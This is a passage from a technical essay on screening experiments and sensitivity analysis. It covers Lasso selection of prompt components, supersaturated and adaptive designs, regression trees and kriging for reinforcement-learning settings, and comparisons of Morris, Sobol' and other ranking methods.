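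minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼbⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the accuracy of prompt i minus the average accuracy, xᵢⱼ is 1 if component j is in that prompt and 0 otherwise, and bⱼ is the component's coefficient. A larger λ makes the penalty heavier. In a balanced design the Lasso moves every ordinary estimate toward zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 2 points, estimates of −9, 3 and 1 become −7, 1 and 0, and the analysis selects the first two components.

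Xie and colleagues chose λ by *cross-validation*. They split the runs into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and picked the λ that gave the best predictions. Since the Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, they then refitted an ordinary regression with only the selected components.

This refit makes the selected components look more certain than they are, because Xie and colleagues selected them using the same data. As a check, they also fitted all fifteen components at once and tested each coefficient. They report ten degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, but 21 runs minus 15 coefficients leaves six. If the tests used ten, they were too lenient.

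### Which components mattered

The table compares the three tuned designs with the untuned and random ones. The last column comes from a later test on new problems, in which Xie and colleagues built a prompt for each design from the three components with the highest coefficients and compared it with an empty prompt. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Design | Selected by the Lasso | Also significant in the full fit | Change in accuracy on new problems |
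|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for 3 active components | 8 | 3 | zero or below |
| Tuned for 4 | 5 | 4 | +1.1 ± 1.3 points |
| Tuned for 5 | 4 | 0 | +1.8 ± 1.6 points |
| Untuned | 1 | 1 | −0.4 points |
| Random | 3 | 1 | +1.1 ± 1.3 points |

The designs agreed most about which components were harmful. All three tuned designs gave strongly negative coefficients to an instruction to define variables and set up equations, and to an instruction to organise the information in a table or list. In the random design, only the equation instruction passed both analyses, though the table instruction also had one of the three lowest coefficients.

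The designs gave less consistent results about which components help. Those tuned for three and four active components both identified "think through this step by step" and an instruction to solve each part of a problem separately. Xie and colleagues write that each tuned design found three or four components that passed both analyses, but their results show none for the design tuned for five.

The test on new problems fits this pattern. It used 100 problems at a time and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds. For eight of the nine designs in the full comparison, a prompt built from the three lowest coefficients reduced accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The exception was the design tuned for three active components. It had fitted its own data best, with eight selected components explaining 91% of the variation between prompts, but eight coefficients can fit a lot of noise in 21 runs.

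None of the supposedly helpful prompts beat the empty prompt by much more than one standard error, and the random design did as well as the one tuned for four. Xie and colleagues attribute the random design's success to chance. They may be right, but the tuned designs' small gains could also be due to chance, and the comparison included only one random design, so it doesn't show that tuning leads to better prompts.

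Xie and colleagues think the gains were small because the model already solved most of the problems. The limit of three components may also explain the small gains. If most of the fifteen components do slight harm, the three best could still be no better than an empty prompt, and none of the 21 runs used one. A reader could reasonably drop the equation and table instructions, but should test the helpful components against an empty prompt before using them.

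### When only a few factors matter

The analysis relies on *effect sparsity*, the assumption that only a few of the candidate factors have a sizeable effect. George Box and Daniel Meyer used it in 1986 to analyse fractional designs without replicates. The analysis here was tuned on the assumption that three to five of the fifteen prompt components mattered. About six would matter at the rate Li found in published experiments, though that rate may be too high.

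Sparsity matters most in a *supersaturated design*, which has more factors than runs. The prompt study was not supersaturated, since it had 21 runs for fifteen factors. Dennis Lin showed in 1993 how to make supersaturated designs by cutting Plackett–Burman designs in half. For example, keeping only the six runs in the twelve-run table in which factor 11 is on (1, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 11) leaves a design for the other ten factors. Each of the ten is on in three of the six runs, but their columns are no longer uncorrelated. Every pair has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3.

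Correlations of this kind are unavoidable with so few runs. In 1962, Kathleen Booth and David Cox proposed keeping them small by minimising the average of s² over all pairs of columns, where s is the number of runs in which the two columns agree minus the number in which they disagree. Here s is always 2 or −2, so the average of s² is 4.

Suppose only factor 5 matters, it raises the response by 6 points, and there is no noise. The average response with a factor on minus the average with it off is then 6 for factor 5 and either 2 or −2 for the others, so the largest difference correctly identifies factor 5.

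Now suppose that factors 2, 5 and 10 each raise the response by 6 points. Relative to the average, the response is +9 in run 1, +3 in run 8 and −3 in the other four runs. The estimates for factors 5 and 10 are still 6, but the estimate for factor 2 falls to 2. Factors 1 and 8 have no effect, but their estimates are also 6. A better analysis couldn't identify the active factors from these six responses, because factors 1, 4 and 5 with effects of 6 points each would have produced the same ones.

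### Missed factors and false ones

Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, measured how often such mistakes happen when the results are also noisy. They simulated experiments with 40 to 200 candidate factors and compared two methods. One makes all the runs at once and selects factors with the Lasso. The other makes the runs in rounds, and after each round drops the factors with the smallest coefficients and selects the strongest.

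In one of their examples, five of 80 factors were active. After 40 runs, the procedure had identified two active factors and dropped 64 inactive ones. Seven more runs on the remaining 14 confirmed two more active factors, and another two runs confirmed the last, for a total of 49 runs.

That example went better than average. The next table gives the average numbers of missed factors and false positives, in that order, when five factors are active. I calculated these counts from the error rates that Han and colleagues report. The largest main effect was four times the standard deviation of the measurement noise in the strong case and twice in the weak case.

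| Candidates | Strong, in rounds | Strong, all at once | Weak, in rounds | Weak, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.2 / 10.6 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 8.4 |
| 80 | 0.7 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 14.8 | 2.1 / 3.0 | 1.2 / 12.3 |
| 120 | 0.7 / 2.0 | 0.1 / 17.4 | 2.1 / 3.5 | 1.3 / 14.9 |
| 200 | 0.4 / 1.9 | 0.05 / 20.1 | 1.8 / 3.8 | 1.0 / 17.7 |

The Lasso selects many false factors because cross-validation optimizes prediction, and a few false factors with small coefficients hardly affect the predictions. But they increase the number of runs needed in the next experiment, since a model with curvature and all two-way interactions has 28 coefficients for six factors and 210 for nineteen.

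Working in rounds avoids most of the false factors but misses more of the real ones, about two out of five when effects are weak. Which mistake is worse depends on the purpose. If a team is looking for settings that make a model unsafe, a false factor leads to some extra runs, but the team may never test a missed one again.

Han and colleagues also increased the number of active factors among 80 candidates from four to twelve. With strong effects, the F1 score of the round-by-round procedure fell from 0.77 to 0.52. It selected about six factors in both cases, so it found only about five of the twelve active ones. The all-at-once Lasso found seven or eight of the twelve but also selected roughly sixteen inactive factors.

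Even when few factors are active, a factor's absence from the shortlist is poor evidence that it has no effect. In another test, Han and colleagues added 72 dummy factors to the eight inputs of a groundwater model. Three of the real inputs had weak effects, and the procedure selected them about as rarely as the dummies, roughly 1.5% of the time.

### Choosing the next run from the results so far

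Han and colleagues use fixed rules to decide which factors to drop. Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, instead choose each run for the information it should give about which factors are active. For a run with settings x and result y, the expected information is

gain(x) = E[log₂ p(y | active factors, past results, x) − log₂ p(y | past results, x)]

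The first term uses the probability of the result for someone who knows which factors are active, and the second uses the probability for someone who doesn't. E is the average over everything still uncertain. The gain is large when different sets of active factors would lead to clearly different results.

Suppose that exactly one of eight factors is active and that there is no noise. Switching on a single factor gives 0.54 bits of information on average, because usually nothing happens. Switching on four factors gives one bit, because either result rules out half of the candidates. Three such runs are enough to find the active factor. With a limit of three factors per run, as in the prompt study, the first run still gives 0.95 bits on average.

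In a real experiment with noise and many factors, this calculation is too slow to repeat before every run. Lejeune Herman and colleagues therefore train a neural network in advance on simulated experiments. In each simulation, the computer draws a set of active factors, their effects and the noise, and the network chooses the runs one after another. The network's score depends on how much better the true set of active factors explains the results than other sets drawn at random. Because the score covers the whole series, the network can learn to choose a run whose main benefit is to make later runs more informative. After a real experiment, a separate calculation gives the probability that each factor is active and a range for the size of its effect.

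In their simulations, the method did at least as well as the best design fixed in advance, and its advantage was largest when there were few runs relative to the number of factors. The simulations assume sparsity, and also that two factors can interact only if each has a main effect. Li's data suggest that the second assumption usually holds, but not always.

Lejeune Herman and colleagues add a penalty during training to stop the network from repeating runs. They argue that a repeated run provides no new information, which is true only without noise. With a noisy harmful-response rate, repeating a run reduces the uncertainty and can be the most useful next step. The network also sets every factor freely, so using it for prompts with exactly three components would require restricting its choices to the 455 allowed prompts and retraining it.

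## Regression trees that find where reinforcement learning succeeds

Some learning programs fail at one combination of settings and succeed every time at another. A main effect averages over both cases, so it is little help in finding where the program works. Christopher Gatti, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, studied this problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The approach had well-known successes, including backgammon and helicopter control, but researchers usually studied its settings through simple comparisons that could easily miss interactions. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone (2011) had already searched widely for links between the parameters of learning methods and the problems they were used on. Gatti used designed experiments, and later regression trees.

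### A car that has to leave a valley

*An empirical analysis of reinforcement learning using design of experiments* (Gatti, Embrechts and Linton, 2013) used a standard simulated task called the mountain car. A car starts in a valley with an engine too weak to drive it straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. At each time step the program drives forwards, drives backwards or does nothing.

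A small neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The learning method, TD(λ), corrects the network after every step. Let V be the estimate for the current step, V′ the estimate for the next one, and r the reward just received. The error to correct is

error = r + γV′ − V

The experiment varied three parameters:

- γ sets how much future rewards count. A reward 35 steps away, roughly the length of a successful drive, keeps 17% of its value when γ is 0.95 and 70% when γ is 0.99.
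- λ sets how much of the earlier corrections carries over into the current one.
- ε is the share of steps on which the program takes the action with the highest estimate. On the other steps it acts at random. (Most textbooks use ε for the random share.)

Gatti and colleagues trained ten networks at each of the 135 combinations of nine λ values, five γ values and three ε values, for a total of 1,350 runs. They counted a run as converged if its driving times settled down during training and the trained car then left the valley in all 200 test attempts. The times settled down in 1,051 runs, but only 656 runs, or 49% of the total, also passed the test. Some combinations converged in all ten runs and others in none.

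To describe this pattern, they fitted a *logistic regression*, which models the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of terms in the factors. They included squared and interaction terms. The terms in γ alone account for about 70% of the improvement in fit. The table gives the chance of convergence when ε is 0.8, calculated from their published coefficients. These are rounded, so the figures may be off by a point or so.

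| | γ = 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 3% | 23% | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| λ = 0.4 | 6% | 37% | 69% | 80% | 76% |
| λ = 0.7 | 13% | 45% | 67% | 70% | 56% |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.7 helps when γ is 0.96 but hurts when γ is 0.99. The main effect of λ is therefore close to zero, so screening only for main effects could easily have eliminated λ.

### What mattered once the car had learned

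To study speed and performance more closely, Gatti and colleagues picked a smaller region where training often succeeded, with λ from 0.6 to 0.8, γ from 0.97 to 0.99 and all three values of ε. In this region, 183 of the 270 runs (68%) converged, compared with 44% elsewhere. It probably wasn't the best choice, because according to the fitted model, lowering λ to 0.4 would have raised the chance of convergence from 56% to 76% at γ = 0.99. They may have chosen the region because the driving times settled down in all but three of its runs.

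All three parameters affected how quickly training converged. Only γ clearly affected how many steps the trained car needed, and it changed that number by just four or so. Gatti and colleagues conclude that the parameters strongly affect whether the car learns but barely affect how well it drives afterwards.

The second half of that conclusion warrants some caution. The degrees of freedom implied by their results show that each factor entered the analysis as a straight line, so the analysis could have missed a peak at the middle value of λ or ε. They also removed the runs that did not converge. Suppose one setting succeeds in three runs out of ten and needs 28 steps when it does, while another succeeds every time and needs 30. The first would look better in this analysis, though almost anyone would choose the second.

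The best value of γ was 0.99, the highest tested. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends checking for this, because a best setting at the edge of the range suggests that a better one may lie outside it. Here, little room remains above 0.99, and Gatti and colleagues saw behaviour change abruptly at γ = 1.

### Backing up a truck

The next task, backing a truck with a trailer into a loading dock, is harder because a trailer pushed backwards can fold against the cab. In *An application of the temporal difference algorithm to the truck backer-upper problem*, Gatti and Embrechts (2014) trained a network that could turn the wheels left, turn them right or keep them straight. After 27,600 simulated attempts, it had reached the dock in 99% of the last 500.

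Gatti and Embrechts found their settings partly by trial and error, and small changes to them sometimes stopped the network from learning. Their definition of success required the trend in the success rate to be flatter than 1 × 10⁻⁶ per attempt, but they report a trend of −8.66 × 10⁻⁶. Either one of these figures is a misprint or the run did not meet the definition. Changing this threshold can move the boundary of the region where an experiment finds that learning succeeds.

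Gatti's doctoral thesis, *Design of experiments for reinforcement learning* (2014), searches for working settings in two stages. The first, *sequential CART*, uses trees to find regions of the parameter space where learning usually converges. The second fits a surrogate model to the performance inside such a region. Gatti applied sequential CART to the mountain car, the truck and a truck with two trailers. *The Tandem Truck Backer-Upper Problem* (Gatti, 2015) describes the truck with two trailers as nearly impossible for an unaided human to back up. The book version of the thesis (Gatti, 2016) includes a surrogate for the first two tasks but not for the third.

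### How a tree splits the runs

A regression tree divides the runs into groups by thresholds on the factors and predicts the average response in each group. Leo Breiman and three colleagues described the usual algorithm in 1984 and named it CART, for classification and regression trees.

In this invented example, a filter gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks the request if the score is above a threshold. A team tests eight thresholds, half of them with web search on.

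| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Harmful answers | 5% | 6% | 4% | 5% | 15% | 16% | 14% | 15% |

The average rate is 10%. The algorithm measures how far the runs are from their average by adding up the squared differences:

(5 − 10)² + (6 − 10)² + (4 − 10)² + … + (15 − 10)² = 204

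The algorithm then tries every possible split, calculates the same sum around each group's average, and keeps the split with the smallest total. Splitting on the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 gives one group with an average of 5% and another with an average of 15%. The sum of squares is 2 in each group, so the total falls from 204 to 4. Splitting between 0.3 and 0.4 would leave 84, and splitting by web search would leave 202. The algorithm therefore splits on the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the two nearest runs.

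It repeats the search within each group until it meets a stopping rule. The final groups are the *leaves* of the tree. Each leaf corresponds to a rectangular block of settings, because every split is a threshold on a single factor (Horiguchi, Pratola and Santner, 2020, *Assessing variable activity for Bayesian regression trees*).

To find an operating region, the team looks for leaves with an acceptable average and reads off the conditions that lead to them. If the limit is 8%, the region here is "threshold below 0.5". But no run tested a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, so the rate could start to rise anywhere in that gap. A careful team would use the range from 0.1 to 0.4, or make another run at 0.5. It would also check the individual runs in the leaf, since a leaf that averages 5% can include settings where the rate is 12%.

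The usual measure of a factor's *importance* is the total reduction in the sum of squares from all the splits on that factor. The first split gives the threshold an importance of 200. If the algorithm then split both groups by web search, each split would reduce the sum by 1, and web search would have an importance of 2.

For a yes-or-no response such as convergence, one can code success as 1 and failure as 0. If a share p of n runs succeed, the sum of squares is np(1 − p). For example, when 8 of 20 runs converge, the sum is 20 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.8. If 7 of the 9 runs with high γ converge and only 1 of the 11 with low γ does, splitting on γ reduces the sum to about 2.5. Most software for classification trees uses the Gini index, which leads to the same splits for a yes-or-no response.

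Trees deal well with interactions like the one between λ and γ. After a split on γ, the algorithm can select high values of λ in one branch and low values in the other, without anyone specifying the interaction in advance. Slanted boundaries are harder for trees to represent. If learning works whenever the sum of two settings stays below some limit, a tree can only approximate the boundary with a staircase, and each step needs several runs.

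### Spreading the first runs and adding more where they succeed

The first stage needs runs from all over the parameter space. A grid like the one for the mountain car is inefficient because it repeats the same few values of every factor. If λ had not mattered, the 135 combinations would have contained only 15 different settings of γ and ε.

*Latin hypercube sampling* avoids the repetition. For n runs, it divides the range of each factor into n equal intervals and uses each interval exactly once. With five runs and two factors, one can put the first factor's intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and shuffle the second factor's, for example into 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The five runs then fall in the cells

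(1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 5), (4, 2), (5, 4)

with a random point inside each cell. Every factor takes five different values, and it still does if the other factor proves irrelevant. Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse (2025), in *A tutorial on kriging-based stochastic simulation optimization*, describe it as the most common way to choose the first runs for a surrogate model. An unlucky shuffle can still put all the points on a diagonal, which makes the two factors impossible to separate. Software therefore often generates many samples and keeps one whose points are far apart.

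Sequential CART fits a tree to these first runs, finds the leaves where most runs converged, and puts the next runs there. Suppose learning works only in the middle half of the range of each of three parameters, which is one eighth of the space. If 80 runs are spread evenly, about ten land in this region. If the first 40 are spread evenly and the tree finds the region correctly, the other 40 can all go inside it, for a total of about 45 runs there.

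The saving depends on finding the good region. If learning works only in the middle third of each range, that region is 1/27 of the space, and 40 runs scattered at random all miss it about 22% of the time. A run inside it can also fail because of an unlucky seed. An experimenter searching for small regions should therefore keep some later runs outside the promising leaves. The same applies to a safety team looking for a small region where a system behaves badly.

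### Why a tree from few runs is unreliable

In the filter example, one split was far better than all the others. When the two best candidates for the first split are almost equally good, noise determines which one the tree uses, and everything below that split can change as a result.

In an invented example, a filter and a system prompt each lower the true harmful-response rate by 4 points, from 14% with neither to 10% with either one and 6% with both. A team tests each combination twice. Without noise, the total sum of squares is 64, and splitting on either factor reduces it to 32. If the standard deviation between replicates is 1.5 points, the difference between the two estimated effects has a standard error of 1.5 points. Because the true effects are equal, each factor is equally likely to provide the first split.

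If the tree can keep growing, its next splits use the other factor, and the two get similar importance. But if the team requires at least four runs in every leaf, the tree must stop after one split. One factor then gets all of the importance and the other none, although their true effects are identical. Repeating the experiment could easily reverse the result.

Trees also find structure where there is none. If eight runs differ only by noise, a split chosen in advance removes one seventh of the sum of squares on average. The algorithm takes the best of many splits, so it usually removes more. The good leaf also tends to look better than it is, because the algorithm has grouped the runs that happened to turn out well.

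### Making the region more trustworthy

The easiest safeguard is a minimum leaf size. In the filter example, requiring four runs per leaf prevents the split on web search, which separates averages that differ by 1 percentage point. With 400 prompts per run and a rate near 5%, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so the difference is probably noise. The minimum can also hide real effects, as it did for the filter and the system prompt, so a factor missing from a small tree may still matter.

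Resampling shows how much the tree depends on particular runs. The team draws a new set of runs from the old ones, with replacement, and fits another tree. After several hundred repetitions, it can count how often the trees split first on each factor and how often each setting falls in a good leaf. A setting that falls in a good leaf in 95% of the trees is a safer choice than one that does so in 60%. If every combination has replicates, resampling within each combination makes sense because it keeps every combination in the data. Random forests average many such trees to get steadier predictions.

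Resampling only reuses the existing results, though. To check the chosen region, the team needs fresh runs inside it, at settings drawn at random. If 30 new runs all meet the limit, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such runs would fail. The 68% convergence rate in the mountain car region has no such check, because it comes from the same runs that Gatti and colleagues used to choose the region. Reusing runs this way tends to exaggerate the rate, probably only slightly with 270 runs, but the effect could be large with a dozen.

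*Bayesian additive regression trees*, or BART, take the uncertainty into account more directly. The prediction is a sum of many small trees,

f(x) ≈ g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₘ(x)

and each tree contributes only a little. Instead of keeping the single best set of trees, the computer draws thousands of sets, favouring those that fit the data and agree with prior assumptions about the trees. If 900 out of 1,000 sets predict an average rate below 8% at some setting, the model gives that setting a 90% chance of meeting the limit on average. The standard version assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, which is wrong for harmful-response rates between 3% and 30%.

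Users of BART often rank factors by counting how many splits each one gets, but the counts can be misleading. Horiguchi and colleagues generated data from this function, in which each factor varies between 0 and 1:

f = (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₃ − 0.5)

The last term produces three quarters of the function's variance, but x₁ and x₂ each got more splits than x₃ because their interaction takes more rectangular blocks to approximate than a straight line does. Horiguchi and colleagues derive exact variance-based measures for BART that avoid this problem.

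### Mapping performance inside the region

A tree gives one prediction for the whole leaf, so it can't show whether the response improves toward one side. To show this in the second stage, Gatti used *kriging*, a surrogate model that bases each prediction mainly on the results at nearby settings. In machine learning, kriging is better known as *Gaussian process regression*.

The model starts from an overall mean β₀ and adds a smooth random deviation M(x) at each setting x. Deviations at nearby settings are strongly correlated. A common choice is to let the covariance of two settings at distance d be

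k = σ² exp(−d²/2l²)

Here σ² is the variance of the deviations, and the *length-scale* l sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale.

Ordinary kriging treats every measurement as exact, so its predictions pass through all the data. For noisy measurements this would turn random errors into bumps in the map. *Stochastic kriging*, which Bruce Ankenman, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum introduced in 2010, adds the noise to the model. Amini and Van Nieuwenhuyse give the prediction at a new setting x as

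μ(x) = β₀ + **k**ᵀ(K + K_ε)⁻¹(ȳ − β₀**1**)

In this formula, ȳ lists the average result at each tested setting, and **1** is a column of ones. **k** contains the covariances between the new setting and the tested ones, and K contains the covariances among the tested ones. K_ε is the addition for noise. If setting i has nᵢ replicates and a noise variance of τᵢ², its entry on the diagonal of K_ε is

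τᵢ²/nᵢ

which is the sampling variance of the average at that setting. A larger entry gives the result less weight.

With only one tested setting, the calculation fits on a line. Suppose the overall mean is 10%, σ² is 16, and a single run with a noise variance of 4 gives a rate of 4%. At that setting, the prediction is

10 + 16/(16 + 4) × (4 − 10) = 5.2%

so the model treats a fifth of the surprising difference as noise. One length-scale away, the covariance falls from 16 to 9.7, and the prediction is 7.1%.

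The model also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which helps in deciding whether to repeat a setting or try a new one. The next table continues the example, assuming the overall mean is known. Its figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Runs | At the first setting | One length-scale away |
|---|---|---|
| One run at the first setting | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Four runs at the first setting | 1.0 | 3.2 |
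| One run at each of the two settings | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Three replicates at the first setting make the prediction there much more precise but hardly improve it at the second setting, one length-scale away. A single run at the second setting improves the prediction there far more. A team mapping a region should therefore spread out most of its runs and save replicates for settings it may use.

Some replicates are necessary anyway, because the formula includes the noise variances. The textbook chapter *Heteroskedasticity* describes stochastic kriging as relying on heavy replication. If the noise is normally distributed, an estimate of its variance from n replicates has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 47% with ten replicates and 100% with three. A team that can do only two or three runs per setting would do better to estimate the variance between training seeds from all the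 settings together. It can then add the variance due to the limited number of prompts separately at each setting, which is p(1 − p)/400 for 400 independent prompts.

If every run uses the same prompts, the errors at different settings are correlated. *Root Finding and Metamodeling for Rapid and Robust Computer Model Calibration* (2026) represents this shared randomness with off-diagonal entries in the noise matrix. Without these entries, the fitted model can include the shared error as part of the system's behavior, and it understates how precisely the data compare one setting with another.

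Kriging works best when the response changes smoothly, but the boundary between learning and not learning may be abrupt. If it is, a single length-scale has to fit both the sharp change and the flat regions beside it. Trees divide the space into parts, which according to *Heteroskedasticity* works less well when the underlying process is smooth and the noise is large. Gatti uses trees first and kriging second, which applies each method where it is stronger.

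Failed runs can still make the average misleading inside the region. If half the cars leave the valley in 30 steps and the other half are still there at the limit of 500, the average is 265 steps, which is far from the result of any run. *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling* (2022) notes that standard stochastic kriging does not directly estimate the shape of the noise distribution, so its map would not show the two groups. Dropping the failed runs gives a sensible average again but hides how often runs fail. A team can instead map the chance of success and the performance in successful runs separately, then choose a setting that is acceptable on both.

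## Seven ranking methods compared on three simulators

The choice of ranking method would matter little if every method put the factors in the same order. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, checked this by applying seven methods to three environmental simulators:

- GR6J calculates a river's flow from rainfall and evaporation. It has six parameters.
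- SimplyP adds sediment and phosphorus to the river. It has up to 30 parameters, of which the comparison used 13.
- STICS simulates a growing crop and the soil around it. It has about 200 parameters. Newman and colleagues started with more than 50, found that many had almost no effect, and kept 12.

Four of the methods fit a statistical model (a linear regression, a regression tree, a random forest or a Gaussian process) to the runs and calculate each parameter's importance from it. The other three (Morris, Sobol' and VARS-TO) need specially arranged runs.

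Newman and colleagues used 10,000 combinations of parameter values for every method except the Gaussian process, for which they used 500 because its software froze at 1,000. They don't give separate run totals for each method, so their study shows how far the rankings agree but not which method needs the fewest runs. Computing time hardly mattered to them, since even STICS finished 10,000 runs in about two hours.

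### Changing one factor at a time from many starting points

In 1991 Max Morris proposed repeating one-at-a-time testing from random starting points instead of using a single baseline. His method uses the *elementary effect* of a factor, which is the change in the output when that factor rises by a step Δ, divided by the step:

EEᵢ = (f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, x_k))/Δ

The experimenter picks a random combination and changes one factor at a time, keeping each change, until every factor has changed once. With k factors, such a path takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per factor. Repeating this for r paths takes r(k + 1) runs, or 110 runs for ten factors and ten paths.

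Two numbers then summarise each factor. The mean of the absolute values,

μᵢ* = (|EEᵢ₁| + |EEᵢ₂| + … + |EEᵢᵣ|)/r

measures its overall influence, and the absolute values prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling. The standard deviation σᵢ of the elementary effects, with their signs, measures how much the effect varies from place to place. A large σᵢ means that the factor interacts with others or has a curved effect, but it doesn't show which.

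Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, tried this on a simple flood model with eight inputs. Five paths (45 runs) showed that three inputs, including the river's width, had no visible influence on the water level or the cost of the dyke. They fixed those three and studied the other five more closely.

### Dividing up the variance

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', measure importance as a share of variance. Suppose that all the factors vary independently at random over their ranges, so that the output Y varies too. The *first-order index* of factor i is

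Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ])/Var(Y)

The numerator takes the average output at each value of the factor and measures how much that average varies. The *total index* is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)]/Var(Y)

The numerator here is the variance of Y that remains when all the other factors are fixed, averaged over their possible settings. The total index Tᵢ includes the factor's own share of the variance and that of every interaction involving it, so the difference between Tᵢ and Sᵢ is the share due to those interactions.

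Suppose Y = 3A + B + 4AB, where A and B are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The three terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of Y is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26.

| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9/26 = 0.35 | (9 + 16)/26 = 0.96 |
| B | 1/26 = 0.04 | (1 + 16)/26 = 0.65 |

The total indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both factors. Ranking by main effects would wrongly drop B as unimportant. The formula becomes Y = 1 + 7A when B is +1 and Y = −1 − A when B is −1, so B determines whether raising A increases the output a lot or reduces it slightly.

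Morris's method also detects B, but it ties B with A. The elementary effects of A are 7 and −1, and those of B are 5 and −3, so both factors have a μ* of 4 and a σ of 4. The total index ranks A higher because it squares the effects before averaging them, which gives 25 for A and 17 for B. Both results are valid. Squaring gives extra weight to large effects, which may suit someone who worries about rare large changes.

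The usual way to estimate the indices starts with two random samples of N combinations each. For every factor, the experimenter then makes another N combinations by copying the first sample and replacing only that factor's values with those from the second. With k factors, this takes N(k + 2) runs. For ten factors and N = 1,000, the method needs 12,000 runs, compared with 110 for Morris's method.

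### Where the rankings agreed

Newman and colleagues rescaled each method's scores so that they add up to 1. The table shows the scores of the leading parameters for one output per simulator: river flow on a day in July 2018 (GR6J), dissolved phosphorus on a dry summer day (SimplyP) and the weight of the barley harvest (STICS). The Sobol' scores are based on the total index.

| Method | GR6J: exchange with groundwater | GR6J: threshold for that exchange | SimplyP: groundwater delay | SimplyP: phosphorus in groundwater | STICS: time until grain filling |
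|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Sobol' | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| VARS-TO | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Regression tree | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

All seven methods picked the same two parameters for GR6J and the same leading parameter for STICS. Newman and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure the overall agreement between the rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.80 for GR6J, 0.89 for SimplyP and 0.83 for STICS.

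These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. If seven methods agreed only on which two of GR6J's six parameters mattered, and ordered those two and the other four at random, W would still average about 0.73. The methods are also not independent, since VARS-TO estimates a quantity proportional to the Sobol' total index, and a random forest consists of regression trees.

The scores differed more between methods than the rankings did. In SimplyP, the Sobol' index scores the groundwater delay almost four times as high as the groundwater phosphorus, Morris's method scores it about twice as high, and linear regression scores the two equally. Much of that difference probably comes from squaring, because a factor with twice the effect of another contributes four times the variance. A team that only needs the ranking can ignore these differences, but they can change which factors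 fall below a cutoff such as 0.05.

The linear regression for GR6J explained only about 30% of the variance but still found the right two parameters, which was partly luck. Linear regression can miss a factor entirely if the output rises and then falls as the factor increases, or if the factor acts only through an interaction, as B nearly does in the example above.

Newman and colleagues prefer Sobol' indices, because the first-order and total indices are easy to interpret and together reveal interactions. They suggest adding a regression tree to see what form the interactions take. They also warn that the choice of parameter ranges can matter a great deal. In STICS, some parameter combinations produced plants with impossibly large leaf areas, so they narrowed the ranges of the parameters responsible. The ranking also depends on the output, and in SimplyP it changed with the day of the year.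 Even 3,000 combinations were too few for a stable ranking of some outputs of SimplyP and STICS.

### What noise does to each method

These simulators have no noise, unlike a safety test, and this difference affects all seven methods. As before, let s be the standard deviation between replicates, and consider a factor that has no effect.

In Morris's method, each elementary effect comes from the difference between two noisy runs. If the step covers the factor's whole range, the inactive factor gets a μ* of about 1.13s and a σ of about 1.41s, or 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points when s = 1.5 points. Running more paths only estimates these values more precisely, and halving the step doubles them. The inactive factor therefore appears to have a moderate effect and to interact with other factors. One remedy is to include a dummy factor that changes nothing and distrust any factor that scores no higher.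 The signed mean of the inactive factor's elementary effects does approach zero as paths are added, but using signed means would give B a score of only 1.

Noise inflates the Sobol' total index in a similar way. A common estimator compares pairs of runs that differ in one factor and takes half the average squared difference. Independent noise adds s² to that figure and to the total variance. If the noise variance in the example is 6.5, the results become:

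| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Inactive factor | 0 | 0.20 |

The first-order indices shrink, and the inactive factor appears to account for a fifth of the variance through interactions. The experimenter can estimate the noise variance s² from replicates and subtract it. VARS-TO is more affected by noise because it compares outputs at nearby settings, a tenth of the range apart in this study, where the real differences are smallest.

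In linear regression, noise doesn't shift the coefficients on average, but it makes them less certain. Newman and colleagues scored each factor by the size of its coefficient divided by its standard error. An inactive factor scores about 0.8 on average, and as noise grows, the scores of weak factors fall towards that value.

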